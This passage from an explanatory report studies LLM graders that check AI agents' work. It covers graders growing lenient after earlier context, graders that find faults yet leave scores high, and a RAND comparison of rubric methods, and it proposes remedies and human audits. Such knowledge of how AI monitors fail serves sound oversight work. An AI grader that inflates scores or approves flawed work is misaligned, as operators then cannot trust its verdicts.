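The threshold moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, with strong statistical evidence in 13. Sensitivity did not clearly change in any of them. But a change in sensitivity had to be twice as large as a change in threshold to be detected, and 13 of the 15 estimates of the change in sensitivity were slightly positive, so the graders may have become a little better at the task.

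Reduced effort is an unlikely explanation. In the main experiment, the researchers switched off reasoning and limited each grader to a short, fixed answer format, which left little room to reduce effort. When they switched reasoning on for the two Qwen models, false alarms fell to about 6% without earlier context. Compared with the unrelated exchange, an earlier check and repair still lowered the rate by about a fifth of that baseline. Reasoning made these graders far more accurate, but the context still changed their standard.

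Ministral's false alarms fell by another 5.6 points when it had found and repaired a real error earlier in the conversation, so the graders were not simply repeating an earlier verdict of "correct" either. The other two models showed no consistent effect, and the cause of the leniency remains unknown.

In this experiment, leniency was mostly an improvement. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 of them plainly wrong, so a more lenient grader made fewer baseless objections. But whether leniency helps overall depends on how much time each kind of mistake wastes. Based on the figures for Qwen3.6-35B, leniency would lead to 3.5 fewer false alarms and 1.6 more missed errors across 100 correct and 100 wrong solutions. If each false alarm wastes half an hour and each missed error wastes ten hours, leniency saves less than two hours and loses 16.

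The result may not hold for other graders. Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded two Gemma models because instructions to be strict or lenient hardly affected them. In one of these models, the earlier check and repair raised false alarms by 1.6 points. The researchers did not test any leading commercial models.

### Choosing a remedy

Checking one requirement at a time is best supported where the evidence a grader must read is long and scattered. But to check 20 requirements separately in an average coding session from RuVerBench, a grader would have to read about a million tokens instead of 50,000. For research reports, checking requirements in small batches may be a sensible compromise.

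*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), found less benefit in splitting up the grading. It compared five grading methods with experts' scores on essays, biology answers, an AI agent's attempts to order DNA, and chatbots' responses to harmful requests. Giving the grader the whole rubric in one prompt worked best. Breaking the rubric into weighted subcriteria did consistently worse. Checking a list of items one by one had no consistent advantage, though it may help small models or suit long lists.

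The report's best-known figure, a reduction in average error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the whole-rubric graders with weaker models that also received the whole rubric, so it does not measure the benefit of keeping the rubric whole. The graders were older models without reasoning, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The two sets of results are compatible. An essay's quality depends on more than separate facts, so a grader may match an expert's overall score better by judging the essay as a whole. But a grader forming a general impression of a coding agent's work can miss a matter of fact, such as whether the agent read a file before editing it.

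When a grader finds faults but does not lower its score for them, Liu and colleagues suggest having it list the faults and using a fixed rule to calculate the score, though they have not tested this. A fixed rule would stop the grader from inflating the score, but a single mistaken finding could then give good work a low score, so it would be important to check each serious finding again. The rule would also ignore any fault the grader missed, such as most of the experiments with missing claims.

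An operator can easily remove reassuring context by starting each check in a new conversation and, as Lijo's experiment suggests, leaving out claims about how rarely the system errs. For graders like Ministral, however, a new conversation would bring back many baseless objections. It would be better for the operator to set the standard in the instructions and test the grader on both correct and wrong outputs.

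These remedies address known failures, but people who audit a sample of verdicts may discover new ones. The human labels for RuVerBench took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per requirement, so auditing 100 approvals at that rate would take about 20 hours. If the auditors found ten mistakes, the true share of approvals that are wrong could be from about 5% to 18%. The auditors would also need to check some rejections to find out whether the grader is too strict.

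One auditor per verdict may not be enough. On the coding questions, one of the two human groups scored 86.2, below GPT-5.4's 89.4. Peng and colleagues got a better answer key by having the two groups work independently, without seeing any AI verdicts, and then rechecking the cases where the groups disagreed.
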